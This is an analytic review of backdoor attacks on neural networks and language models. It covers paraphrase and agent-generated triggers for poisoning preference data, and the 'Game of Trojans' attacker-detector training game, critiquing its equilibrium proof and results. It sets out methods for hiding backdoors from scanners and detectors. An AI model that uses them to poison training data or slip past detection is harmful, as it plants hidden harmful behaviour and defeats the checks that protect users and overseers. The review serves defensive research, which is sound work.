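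Xu and colleagues also tested nine recent defences on CIFAR-10. Six left the ASR at 100%, and two others left it at 72% and 88%. The ninth, MSPC, looks for training examples whose predictions stay the same when their pixel values are scaled, and it reduced the ASR to 24%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for examples that the network learns quickly, failed because the network learned the strong, generated form of the feature quickly but the weaker form in the relabelled images slowly.

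Neural Cleanse also gave clean and backdoored models similar scores, which is expected when the trigger changes the whole image in a way that depends on the image's content. The main comparison did not include the feature-based scanners BTI-DBF and BAN.

### Paraphrases as triggers for language models

Changes are harder to hide in text than in a photograph, because nearly every word in a prompt carries meaning, while most pixels can change slightly without affecting what the photograph shows. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the generator, which rewrites the prompt so that the prompt's phrasing acts as the trigger.

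The attack targets the stage of training at which a language model learns from human preferences. People mark the better of two responses, and the model learns to write responses like those they preferred. An attacker who supplies some of this data can rewrite prompts and reverse the markings. The resulting model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger, and then gives harmful responses that fit the request. This is harder than attacking a classifier because the model has no single output to learn. With 5% of the data altered, a fixed trigger sentence had an attack success rate of 94% on a text classifier but only 63% on the language model.

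In the simplest design, one discriminator learns to tell rewritten prompts from originals, and the objective rewards the generator for rewrites that the discriminator recognises and that keep the original meaning. The generator then adds the same phrase to every prompt, because a constant phrase is easy to recognise and barely affects the meaning, and the objective doesn't reward variety. However, a defender can find the repeated phrase by counting how often phrases occur.

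Pathmanathan and colleagues remove this shortcut by adding a second, weaker discriminator. The generator is now rewarded only if the stronger discriminator (seven billion parameters) detects the trigger and the weaker one (about one billion) does not. A constant phrase no longer scores well because both can detect it. The generator instead learns to use wording that depends on the topic of each prompt, which takes a more capable model to detect.

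However, the weaker discriminator also learned to recognise the triggers eventually, only more slowly than the stronger one. The method relies on this difference in speed, and the quality of the generator depends on when its training stops.

The attacker uses the stronger discriminator because they have no access to the victim's model and cannot check directly whether it will learn a given trigger. That model can learn to associate a behaviour with a trigger only if it can distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones. The discriminator is a language model of similar size trained to make this distinction, so if it succeeds, the victim's model can probably learn the same distinction from examples. This does not guarantee that the backdoor will work, because the victim's model must also learn to change its responses when the trigger is present. COMBAT's surrogate is a more direct test because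 it is itself poisoned.

Two results support the substitution. Triggers developed with one seven-billion-parameter discriminator also worked on victim models from two other families. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that when they only asked a language model to paraphrase prompts in an informal style, its output did not reliably install a backdoor, but it did after they trained that model against the two discriminators.

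A defender's model of the same size as the stronger discriminator could learn to recognise any trigger that the discriminator can. The defender would need labelled examples of triggered prompts, which are hard to obtain, but the attack is not designed to hide its triggers from a capable model that has seen enough of them.

### Success rates, variants and unlearning

Attack success is hard to measure when the harmful response can take any form, so Pathmanathan and colleagues used a separate model to rate the responses to the original and the triggered prompt. They counted a success when the triggered response was worse by more than a cutoff, set one standard deviation above the average difference for a clean model. If those differences follow a normal distribution, a model with no backdoor would have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 16%, so a low ASR may not be evidence of a backdoor.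 GPT-4's ratings gave similar results for the generated triggers.

The table compares these triggers with a constant sentence, before and after safety training, which here means further training on examples of harmless behaviour.

| Share of data altered | Constant sentence | Generated triggers | Constant sentence after safety training | Generated triggers after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
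| 1% | 50% | 29% | 26% | 22% |
| 3% | 58% | 46% | 37% | 35% |
| 5% | 64% | 57% | 44% | 47% |

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that generated triggers trailed constant ones by 21 percentage points when the attacker altered 1% of the data and by seven points at 5%. These gaps are larger than they suggest when they describe generated triggers as just as effective and only slightly harder to install. After safety training, the two kinds of trigger were at about the same level, so varying the trigger gave the attack little protection against that training.

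The generated triggers activated the backdoor more often when their wording varied. Pathmanathan and colleagues sampled 100 rewritten versions of each of 512 test prompts that the victim model had not seen in training. On average, 40% to 60% of the versions activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for the stylistic paraphraser. The paraphraser's rate is close to what a clean model might score, so its triggers may have barely installed a backdoor to compare against.

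The upper end of the 40% to 60% range comes from cautious sampling, where about 60% of the generator's versions worked but only 10% were different from one another. With freer sampling, 41% to 46% worked and 99% were different. The second result matters more to a defender because it means an attacker can produce dozens of different working triggers for a single prompt.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested whether a defender who had already found some of the triggers could remove such a backdoor by attaching them to clean prompts and retraining the model to respond properly. A backdoor that uses a constant sentence has only one trigger to find. The backdoor with generated triggers resisted this unlearning better than the constant one, even when the defender knew 1,000 triggers. Requiring the generator to put every trigger at the front of the prompt favoured the defender.

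Pathmanathan and colleagues say that the number of triggers used to poison the model was also 1,000. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, since 5% of the training set is about 3,750 prompts. The defender may therefore have known only about a quarter of the triggers.

Unlearning many triggers at once worked much better for Qiao and colleagues, but their triggers had only nine pixels. The space of paraphrases is far larger, and 1,000 examples may cover little of it. A defender might do better by training their own generator to explore that space, but this is untested.

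### Triggers written by an agent

An attacker can also get natural-sounding triggers without training a generator. In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on an existing language model proposes a trigger that suits a topic, writes the poisoned examples and starts the fine-tuning. The resulting backdoors made models favour a particular brand, state falsehoods about a subject or write biased peer reviews.

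In the brand experiment, 200 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 94% to 96% on three open models, and ten examples gave 31% to 61%. A simple fixed prefix had an ASR of 95% to 100% with the same 200 examples, so the experiment does not support Li and colleagues' description of the agent's backdoors as more effective than handmade ones. They make a stronger case that the backdoors are hard to remove, reporting that further fine-tuning, pruning and two other defences often left the ASR above 60%.

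The agent's triggers vary less than AdvBDGen's. Each backdoor has its own trigger phrase, and only the text around it changes from example to example. The phrase is hard to notice because ordinary users might write it.

A defender might ask a language model to judge whether each training example looks suspicious. AutoBackdoor makes this harder because its agent has already applied a similar test, rewriting examples in which the trigger seems awkward and discarding those it cannot fix. A judge that looks for unnatural wording would therefore probably find little. A judge could instead look for patterns across many examples, such as the same brand appearing whenever a topic comes up, which the agent's review of individual examples does not cover.

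### Where variety helps the attacker

Varying the trigger protects a backdoor best against defences that depend on the trigger's exact form. Neural Cleanse relies on finding a single pattern that works on every input. Phrase counting relies on repeated text, and in the AdvBDGen experiments it exposed the constant-sentence trigger but not the generated ones. The success of unlearning from known triggers depends on how well they represent the unknown ones.

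Natural wording was enough to protect the backdoor against two text-based defences, even when the trigger was a fixed sentence. A perplexity check, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, missed both the generated triggers and a constant sentence in plain English. Translating prompts into another language and back did not reliably remove either kind of trigger.

Pathmanathan and colleagues did not run a scanner on their models, but they argue that the search methods from a 2024 competition assume a trigger with a fixed position and a known maximum length, and that their own triggers need not have either. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues has not been tested on these triggers. It would probably struggle as well, because it looks for strings that recur in text the model has memorised, and prompt-specific triggers may share no such string.

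A defence can also target what the trigger variants have in common. However different they look, they all produce the same change in the model's behaviour, so their effects should converge somewhere in the network. Latent adversarial training uses this by perturbing the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful responses, while training it to respond properly anyway. The defender does not need to know any trigger, and the method does not depend on how many wordings are possible.

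Pathmanathan and colleagues added a test of this method to the AAAI 2026 version of their paper. It greatly reduced the ASR of both the generated triggers and the constant sentence. This is the best evidence against the idea that variety makes a backdoor resilient in general, although it comes from a single implementation. They warn that adversarial training often makes a model less capable, and their main results do not measure that loss.

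In the BAN experiments on image classifiers, Neural Cleanse missed every model with an Input-Aware backdoor, whose trigger varies between images. The feature-based scanners BTI-DBF and BAN detected nearly all of these models.

Defences that look inside the network can still fail. Fine-Pruning failed against both COMBAT and GCB. The reason is fairly clear for GCB, whose trigger is a feature of ordinary images. The neurons that detect it are active on clean data, so pruning keeps them. A defence of this kind needs an internal state that triggers produce and clean inputs do not.

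An attacker can also try to remove that state by matching the features of triggered and clean images, as Tan and Shokri did. Huynh and colleagues cite later image attacks that combine this aim with a trained generator. None of the four attacks in this section that train a generator has a feature-matching term in its objective. LIRA and COMBAT limit the visible change, GCB keeps its images realistic, and AdvBDGen preserves the meaning of the prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that the next step is to look for backdoors that survive defences acting on the model's internal activity.

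## The repeated game between attacker and detector

Most of the attackers described so far designed a backdoor against a fixed defence. In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu and colleagues instead have the attacker and detector take turns retraining, each against the other's latest version. The paper offers a proof that the attacker eventually wins.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced MNTD, a detector that judges a model by its outputs. The defender trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored reference models, gives them all the same ten inputs, and trains a small network to use their outputs to tell the two kinds apart. MNTD's average AUC over nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews was 0.97.

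The defender does not know the trigger, so the ten inputs will almost never contain it. MNTD still works because training a backdoor into a model also changes its responses to inputs unrelated to the trigger. The backdoor can work without this side effect, so an attacker who can measure it can try to train it away.

### What each side optimises

In each round, the detector learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs on random noise. The attacker then retrains the backdoored models until the detector classifies their outputs as clean, while trying to preserve the backdoor and the accuracy on clean inputs. This detector compares whole models, whereas the discriminator that Tan and Shokri used compared features inside a single network.

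Write f_b for the backdoored model, f_c for a clean one, and z_b and z_c for their outputs on random inputs. The detector h takes an output and returns the probability that it came from a clean model. If x is an ordinary input with label y, x′ the same input with the trigger, y_t the target class and ℓ the classification loss, then the attacker chooses f_b to minimise, and the detector chooses h to maximise,

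E[ log(1 − h(z_b)) ] + E[ log h(z_c) ] + E[ ℓ( f_b(x′), y_t ) ] + E[ ℓ( f_b(x), y ) ]

where E is an average over the inputs concerned.

- The term log(1 − h(z_b)) is close to 0 when the detector recognises backdoored outputs and strongly negative when it takes them for clean. The two sides fight over this term.
- The term log h(z_c) is close to 0 when the detector recognises clean outputs. It stops the detector from simply calling everything backdoored. The attacker has no direct influence on it.
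- The last two terms are the classification losses that LIRA's classifier also minimises, the first to raise the attack success rate (ASR) and the second to protect clean accuracy.

The detector can't affect the two classification losses, so it is trained only to maximize the sum of the two logarithms. Suppose it assigns clean outputs a 0.9 probability of being clean and backdoored outputs a 0.1 probability. Its score is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21. If it assigns 0.5 to every output, its score is 2 × log 0.5, or about −1.39. The attacker can push a particular detector's score far below −1.39 by fooling it completely, but the detector can always retrain and return to that score by assigning 0.5 to everything. Against a detector that keeps adapting, the attacker can therefore at best hold the score at −1.39.

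### The proof and its origin

Sahabandu and colleagues claim that, at the optimum of this game, the outputs of backdoored and clean models on random inputs have identical distributions. The proof starts by holding the attacker's model fixed and asking what the best detector would do. Let q_b(z) and q_c(z) be how often an output z comes from a backdoored and a clean model. The best answer for that output is

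h*(z) = q_c(z) / ( q_c(z) + q_b(z) )

An output that is three times as common among clean models should get 0.75, for example. Putting this detector back into the two logarithmic terms gives

−log 4 + 2 · JSD( q_b, q_c )

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The attacker therefore does best on these terms by making q_b equal to q_c. The best detector then answers 0.5 for every output, and its score is −log 4, the −1.39 of the example. (The published proof leaves out the constant, which does not affect where the minimum lies.)

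Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues made the same argument in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) about a method of generating realistic data. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. At the optimum, the artificial data have the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every example. *Game of Trojans* (2024) replaces the real data with the outputs of clean models and the artificial data with the outputs of backdoored models. It does not cite Goodfellow and colleagues, but a 2022 predecessor by Sahabandu and colleagues does, and it calls the backdoored model the generator and the detector the discriminator.

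To conclude from this theorem that an attacker can escape a real detector, one has to accept four premises:

- A single model can match clean outputs on noise, classify ordinary inputs well and carry a working backdoor.
- Taking turns at training brings both sides to the optimum.
- The attacker can train a good copy of the defender's detector.
- The defender looks only at outputs on random inputs.

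### Can one model do everything at once?

The proof borrowed from GANs does not cover the two classification losses, which have no counterpart in a GAN. It shows that equal distributions minimise the detection terms, but the attacker minimises the sum of all four terms, which may be lowest at a different point. Suppose the model had one adjustable weight w, with a detection loss of w² and a classification loss of (w − 1)². The detection loss is lowest at w = 0, but the sum is lowest at w = 0.5, where the outputs still reveal the backdoor.

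The same thing happens with more weights. Where the distributions are equal, the detection loss is at its minimum, so a very small change to the weights hardly raises it. If the same change noticeably lowers the classification losses, the attacker benefits from making it. The theorem therefore holds exactly only if small changes at that point can't lower the classification losses either.

Sahabandu and colleagues note at the end of the proof that the detection terms depend on random inputs and the classification losses on real data. But the same weights process both kinds of input. Sahabandu and colleagues also argue that large networks have many more parameters than a task requires, which leaves room to satisfy all the terms. This is plausible because a clean network could, for example, be given a small extra part that overrides the answer whenever the trigger appears. On noise without the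 trigger, the modified network would behave exactly like the clean one.

Noise will very rarely contain the trigger by chance. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 16 pixels that works only if every pixel is in the brightest tenth of the range. In uniform random noise, the square would appear at a given position once in 10¹⁶ images. So I see no obstacle in principle, provided the network has room for the extra behaviour and the attacker can choose a suitable architecture.

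In the experiments, though, the terms interfered with each other. Sahabandu and colleagues compared ordinary backdoored models with models that had been through the game. The differences were at most 0.3 percentage points on handwritten digits, and the table gives the other results. A patch replaces part of the input, and a blended trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole input.

| Data and trigger | Clean accuracy, ordinary → game | ASR, ordinary → game |
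|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 61.3% → 60.1% | 100% → 100% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 59.3% → 59.0% | 96.0% → 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 48.3% → 44.7% | 99.9% → 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100, blended | 48.4% → 43.1% | 99.9% → 91.1% |
| SpeechCommand, patch | 83.3% → 74.8% | 98.3% → 95.2% |
| SpeechCommand, blended | 83.1% → 74.1% | 99.1% → 97.0% |

With a patch trigger, clean accuracy on SpeechCommand, a dataset of one-second recordings of spoken commands, fell from 0.833 to 0.748, so the model made about 50% more errors. A customer who had an honestly trained model for comparison, or a contract that specified 80% accuracy, would have rejected it.

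The loss on CIFAR-100 may not be typical. In separate runs with fixed poisoning rates between 5% and 50%, clean accuracy after the game was 48% to 49%, about the same as for ordinary backdoors. The paper does not explain why the two sets of runs differ. On SpeechCommand, clean accuracy was no higher than 76.4% at any of those rates.

Sahabandu and colleagues expect that adjusting how fast each side learns would change this trade-off, but leave that for later work. Their networks were also small and not very accurate. Even without the game, the CIFAR-10 models misclassified about four in ten clean images. A larger network might lose less accuracy when hiding the backdoor, or it might lose more because it starts out more accurate.

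### Does the training reach the optimum?

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN converges to the optimum, provided that both models have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its best possible state in every round, and the generator's distribution then changes in small enough steps. They warned that this guarantee does not carry over to real networks, because training adjusts a network's weights rather than the distribution itself. Training can therefore stop short of the optimum.

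The published algorithm in *Game of Trojans* gives each side one small update before the other moves. It does not ensure that the detector is at its best when the attacker responds.

The detector's limited capacity is a further difficulty. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) derives the link to the Jensen–Shannon divergence by taking the best discriminator from an unrestricted class. A real detector can represent only some functions, so the attacker only needs to make the outputs look alike to that detector. For example, if clean models always have a confidence of 0.5 and backdoored ones alternate between 0.1 and 0.9, a detector that can compare only average confidence does no better than chance, because both averages are 0.5. A detector that measured the spread of the values could easily tell them apart.

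Sahabandu and colleagues argue that the attacker should win because detectors usually have fewer parameters than the models they inspect and cannot keep up. That may well happen, but the proof requires a detector without such limits. If the attacker wins because the detector is too small, the theorem does not guarantee that the attacker would also beat a better one. They nevertheless describe the result as an equilibrium in which no other defender could do better.

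The results suggest that the game had not reached the optimum after 20 rounds, because a detector that moved last still did well above chance in most of the tests. The rounds took between 46 and 78 hours of training in total, depending on the data set. The MNTD paper reports about 14 hours for training a detector for digits once, so an attacker with modest resources could run the game.

The experiments in the 2022 predecessor appeared to match the theorem more closely. Its detector, a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units, gave backdoored models a probability of 0.5 after the game. But on CIFAR-10 it also gave 0.5 to an ordinary backdoored model that had not been trained to evade it. Sahabandu and colleagues suggest that a detector trained against evasive models may do badly on others. So an output of 0.5 can come from a detector that has stopped being useful, as well as from two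 kinds of model that really are alike.

### How good is the attacker's copy?

Sahabandu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't need the defender's own detector, because it can train a substitute and use the substitute's outputs. In their experiments where the attacker moves last, however, they evaluate the models with the detector the attacker has just trained against. The substitute is then an exact copy of the defender's detector, which is the most favourable case for the attacker.

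*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* tested an attacker who knew every weight of its detector, MNTD, and all ten of the detector's inputs. This attacker could always evade MNTD with little loss of accuracy. The paper proposes a version in which the defender gives the detector fixed, secret random weights and trains only the inputs. The attacker knows how this version works but has to practise against a copy with different random weights.

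Secrecy preserved most of the detector's performance. Averaged over the nine tests, the randomised version's AUC was 0.96 against ordinary backdoors and 0.89 against the attacker with a practice copy. The lowest AUC was 0.76, for blended triggers on CIFAR-10. Redrawing the weights is also fairly quick, since the defender can keep the reference models, which take nearly all of the preparation time.

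An attacker who plays the full game might do better than this, because training against a succession of detectors may remove traces that any single detector would have missed. An attacker could also train against many random copies of the detector at once. *Game of Trojans* reports no test against the randomised version of MNTD, so the question remains open.

One later attack suggests that an exact copy may not be necessary. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that MNTD, trained on 4,096 reference models for each data set, missed all of the attack's backdoored models but detected all those made with older attacks. The paper suggests one possible reason is that the attack retrains the models in alternating phases, which makes them behave more like clean ones. The result fits the idea that MNTD relies on a side effect that attackers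 can reduce without targeting a particular detector.

### What noise does not reveal

Even if a backdoored model matches a clean model's outputs on random inputs, its outputs on triggered inputs must differ, because the attacker needs those inputs to go to the target class and a clean model would not put them there. This is true however well the attacker plays the game, so the theorem's protection applies only against a defender who never tries triggered inputs.

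The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows how the defender draws the random inputs. The 2022 predecessor states this assumption and leaves attackers with less information to future work. The theorem's inputs are purely random, whereas the real MNTD starts from noise and then adjusts its inputs together with the detector, because backdoored and clean models respond alike to most inputs.

A further gap is that the theorem, as written, compares the two models' outputs without tracking which input produced which output. Suppose clean models consistently call one noise image a cat and another a dog, and a backdoored model does the reverse. Both answer "cat" half the time, so their output distributions are equal, but a defender who tracks which image got which answer can easily separate them. MNTD keeps this information because it always uses the same inputs in the same order.

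A defender with access to the weights can use even more evidence. Scanners such as BAN examine features or perturb the weights, and Sahabandu and colleagues themselves propose comparing the outputs of intermediate layers. These checks may reveal a backdoor even when the model's final outputs on noise look clean. Trigger inversion uses outputs, but it searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, so the theorem does not cover it either.

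### The tests on other scanners

Sahabandu and colleagues also tested models from the game on three defences that were not used in it: Neural Cleanse, TABOR and STRIP, a run-time check that they adapted to judge whole models. The AUC fell in nearly every case, often to around 0.5, and they concluded that the attack's success was "largely agnostic to the detection mechanism".

But for these tests they also changed the backdoor to an all-to-all one, which sends each class to the next. They said they did this because such scanners are not designed to find all-to-all backdoors. Each comparison therefore changes both the game and the backdoor's goal, and either change could have caused the fall in AUC.

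The earlier MNTD paper provides part of the missing control, since it tested Neural Cleanse, STRIP and MNTD on all-to-all backdoors without any game. The table combines results from the two papers. Each cell gives the AUC for handwritten digits, then for CIFAR-10, all with patch triggers. In the rows with the game, the attacker moves last.

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|
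| One target class, no game | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| One target class, with the game | no result | no result | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| All-to-all, no game | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.63 / at most 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| All-to-all, with the game | 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.58 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The change of goal is enough to explain the results for Neural Cleanse. An all-to-all backdoor reduced its AUC to chance without any game, and adding the game made no clear difference. On CIFAR-10, its AUC also had little room to fall, since it was only 0.586 on ordinary backdoors with one target class.

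By contrast, MNTD detected all-to-all backdoors almost perfectly until the attacker trained against it. Such training therefore does defeat the detector it targets, at least until the owner retrains the detector or reverses its scores.

The results for STRIP are harder to interpret because several AUCs are below 0.5. On digits, the AUC was 0.63 without the game and 0.37 with it, which are about equally far from chance. On SpeechCommand with patch triggers, the AUC fell from 0.75 for ordinary backdoors to 0.22 for the combined attack. A defender who reversed the scores for the combined attack would get 0.78, slightly better than the AUC for ordinary backdoors.

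Not every scanner ended up near chance. On SpeechCommand, Neural Cleanse and TABOR still had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.67. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, TABOR's AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. The MNTD paper has no results for TABOR, so there is no similar control for TABOR's larger losses.

It is also unclear whether the all-to-all backdoors worked, and a scanner that passes a model whose backdoor does not work has missed very little. Sahabandu and colleagues give no ASR for these models, and *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* left SpeechCommand out of its all-to-all test because the ASR was too low. An all-to-all backdoor could hardly have a high ASR on CIFAR-100, where the models classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly, as LIRA's results on Tiny ImageNet suggest.

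The experiment suggests that an attacker can combine the game with another change to get one model past several scanners, at least on digits and CIFAR-10, where all-to-all backdoors are known to work. It is weak evidence that the game itself helps against scanners other than MNTD. A much better test would be to run the game with a single target class and then scan the models with Neural Cleanse, which Sahabandu and colleagues could have done without a new attack.

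### A game played by hand

Khilar played both attacker and detector by hand in a similar contest, using the weights-only method for finding triggers in language models. According to the paper's abstract, attacks broke three successive rules for choosing which weights to examine, but according to the main text, the third had not yet been broken. Two kinds of informed attacker still defeated the final rule.

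In the automated game in *Game of Trojans*, the detector's weights change from round to round, but it always judges the same kind of evidence. Khilar instead changed the rule for selecting the defender's evidence after each defeat. The automated game can run many more rounds, but it cannot show whether a different kind of detector would have caught the final model.

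## How to tell whether the game has converged

*Game of Trojans* ends with the claim that its attacker and detector reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own model. To check such a claim, one first has to settle what counts as convergence. Researchers use the word for at least four situations:

- the losses stop changing;
- a fixed number of rounds ends;
- neither side can improve against the opponent it currently faces;
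- neither side can improve the result it is sure of against every opponent in some class.

An attack can be called undetectable only if the best detector in a stated class does no better than chance against the attacker's models while those models stay fixed.

The other three are weaker evidence. A fixed number of rounds can end whether or not the models have settled. Losses can stay flat because both sides are improving equally fast or because both are stuck. The third situation is an equilibrium if each side has considered every model it could switch to, but training tries only small changes, so it can miss a very different model that would do much better. In a game where one side gains what the other loses, an equilibrium also gives each side the best result it can guarantee. The attacker's best result may still not be good enough, since a game can settle with the detector's AUC still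 at 0.8.

### Two players who never settle

The simplest example replaces the two networks with two numbers. One player chooses x and wants to lower f(x, y) = xy, and the other chooses y and wants to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the product stays at 0 if only one player changes their number.

Suppose that both players follow the slope of f at the same time, with a step size of 0.1:

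- new x = x − 0.1y
- new y = y + 0.1x

From (1, 1) they move to (0.9, 1.1). Their squared distance from the equilibrium was 1 + 1 = 2, and it is now 0.81 + 1.21 = 2.02. The same thing happens from any starting point, because the cross terms cancel:

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 · (x² + y²)

The squared distance therefore grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps it has grown from 2 to 2 × 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 5.41, so the distance has risen from about 1.41 to 2.33. A smaller step size only slows this growth. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous play moves away from the equilibrium in such games at any constant step size.

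The same paper notes that people who train GANs usually let the two sides take turns, as the published algorithm in *Game of Trojans* does. If the second player waits for the new x before moving, the first step leads to (0.9, 1.09) and the outward drift disappears. The players then move around an ellipse, because x² + y² − 0.1xy stays at exactly 1.9. Their distance from the equilibrium stays between about 1.35 and 1.41, and one lap takes about 63 steps. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that, if the steps are not too large, such orbits stay bounded but do not approach the equilibrium.

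The product xy starts at 1, falls to about −0.9 after 16 steps and returns to near 1 after 31. Someone who stopped the game at step 16 would think the first player had won, and someone who stopped it at step 31 would think that player had lost.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that when the players take turns, the average of all the positions so far approaches the equilibrium, even though the latest position never does.

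The example shows that two sides can take turns for ever, each making sensible small improvements, without getting closer to an equilibrium. Real networks may not behave like this. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) treats games of this type as a first step towards a general theory, though its results also cover some simple GANs.

### What each side could still gain

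Loss curves are a poor guide to convergence in GANs, because the generator and the discriminator can undo each other's progress. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed using the duality gap instead, which measures how much the two sides could still gain by switching to their best responses. If M(u, v) is the quantity that the first player lowers by choosing u and the second raises by choosing v, then

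gap(u, v) = max over v′ of M(u, v′) − min over u′ of M(u′, v)

The first term is the result if the second player switches to its best response to u. The second is the result if the first player switches to its best response to v. The gap is never negative and is zero at an equilibrium.

In the xy game, suppose that both numbers must lie between −2 and 2. After eight steps of taking turns, the players are close to (0, 1.38). The game has not converged, although the payoff xy is about 0, as it is at the equilibrium. The second player has almost nothing to gain by switching, because x is about 0. But the first player could switch to x = −2 and lower the product to about −2.76, so the gap is about 2.76.

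Computing the exact duality gap for a GAN is NP-hard, according to *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020), which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Grnarova and colleagues therefore estimate the gap by copying each side's current model and training the copy for a fixed number of steps while its opponent stays unchanged. They use one part of the data to train the GAN, a second to train the copies and a third to measure the result. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it only picks the best opponent from snapshots saved during training.

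On artificial data made of 8, 20 or 25 clusters, the estimated gap went to zero in the runs that learned the true distribution. In unstable runs, where the generator kept jumping between clusters, the gap was large and fluctuated. Another GAN got stuck producing only one of the ten handwritten digits. Its gap was flat but above zero, so someone who waited for the curve to level off would have accepted a generator that missed nine digits.

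An estimate of the duality gap includes only the gains that the search finds, so a weak search makes a game look more settled than it is. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) raises a different objection: GANs trained on complex data may never reach an equilibrium, which would make the gap less useful for monitoring them. This objection is fair if the aim is to produce good pictures, but it is weaker against a test of *Game of Trojans*, because the test is meant to check that paper's claim of an equilibrium.

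Undetectability depends only on the first term, which Grnarova and colleagues call the minimax loss. To measure it, a tester keeps the generator fixed and trains the strongest possible discriminator against it. The test requires only samples of the generator's output, so someone not involved in the original training could run it. For backdoors, the equivalent is to collect the attacker's finished models and train the best possible detector on them.

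### The results after 20 rounds

In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu and colleagues describe an attacker who repeats the two training steps until neither the detector nor the backdoored model improves. But they used 20 rounds in every experiment, and they published no detection results for the intermediate rounds.

The final models were tested against three versions of MNTD, a detector that classifies a model from its outputs. The first dates from before the game. The second comes from the previous round, so the attacker moved last. The third was retrained afterwards, so the defender moved last. The table gives the AUC for each version.

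| Data and trigger | Ordinary backdoor, original detector | After the game, original detector | After the game, attacker moves last | After the game, defender moves last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Digits, blended | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
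| CIFAR-100, blended | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| SpeechCommand, patch | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| SpeechCommand, blended | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

If backdoored and clean models were indistinguishable, the AUC would be about 0.5 whether the attacker or the defender moved last. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, it was 0 when the attacker moved last and 0.883 when the defender did. On digits with a patch trigger, the figures were 0 and 0.623. These results therefore do not show the theorem's equilibrium.

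The AUCs of 0 are stronger evidence against convergence than the 0.883. Swapping a detector's two outputs reverses its scores, which turns an AUC of 0 into 1 without changing the detector's size or type. The swap gives an AUC of at least 0.96 in all eight tests, so a nearly perfect detector existed for every set of final models, and retraining failed to find it.

The attacker had apparently overshot, making its models look cleaner to the detector than real clean ones. Its objective rewards this when the detector is fixed, because the term log(1 − h(z_b)) keeps falling as the detector's confidence that a backdoored model is clean rises, even past its confidence in real clean models.

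The size of the test also affects how to read the last column. Nearly all of the AUCs match multiples of 1/1024, which is what 32 clean and 32 backdoored models would produce, though Sahabandu and colleagues report neither the number of models nor error bars. With 32 of each, random guessing would score between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of tests. Chance could therefore explain the 0.623 on digits but is very unlikely to explain the 0.883 on CIFAR-10. It is also unclear whether the retrained detector was scored on models it had been trained on, which would inflate its AUC.

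On SpeechCommand with a patch, retraining raised the AUC only from 0.04 to 0.28, so most of the scores were still reversed. The most likely explanation is that the detector began its last turn in a very bad position and did not train long enough to recover.

The AUC changes between 0 and 0.88 depending on which side moves last, as we would expect if the two sides were circling like the players in the xy game. But a single round of results cannot establish a cycle, which would require the AUC for every round, measured with each side moving last.

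### An attacker facing an outdated detector

The experiment is much better evidence for the narrower claim that an attacker can defeat a fixed detector. When the AUC is 0, any threshold low enough to catch one backdoored model also flags every clean one. A defender who downloads a published detector and never updates it could be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

The attacker also kept its advantage over older detectors while training against newer ones. The final models reduced the original detector's AUC to 0 in five of the eight tests and to at most 0.19 in the others. An attacker who does not know which version of the detector a defender uses might therefore still succeed, at least if the versions come from the same series.

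That advantage may not last, because a defender who obtains some of the new models can retrain the detector on them. On CIFAR-10, this restored most of the detector's performance. The defender can also rescan models it accepted earlier, since a delivered model does not change unless someone alters its weights. The attacker would then have to evade detectors that did not exist when it finished training, or do the damage before the second scan.

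### Forgetting old attacks

A detector that keeps adapting may stop recognising older attacks. This may be why the detector in the 2022 version of the paper by Sahabandu and colleagues missed an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10. After the game on handwritten digits and on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, the detector still recognised ordinary backdoored models with a probability of 1.

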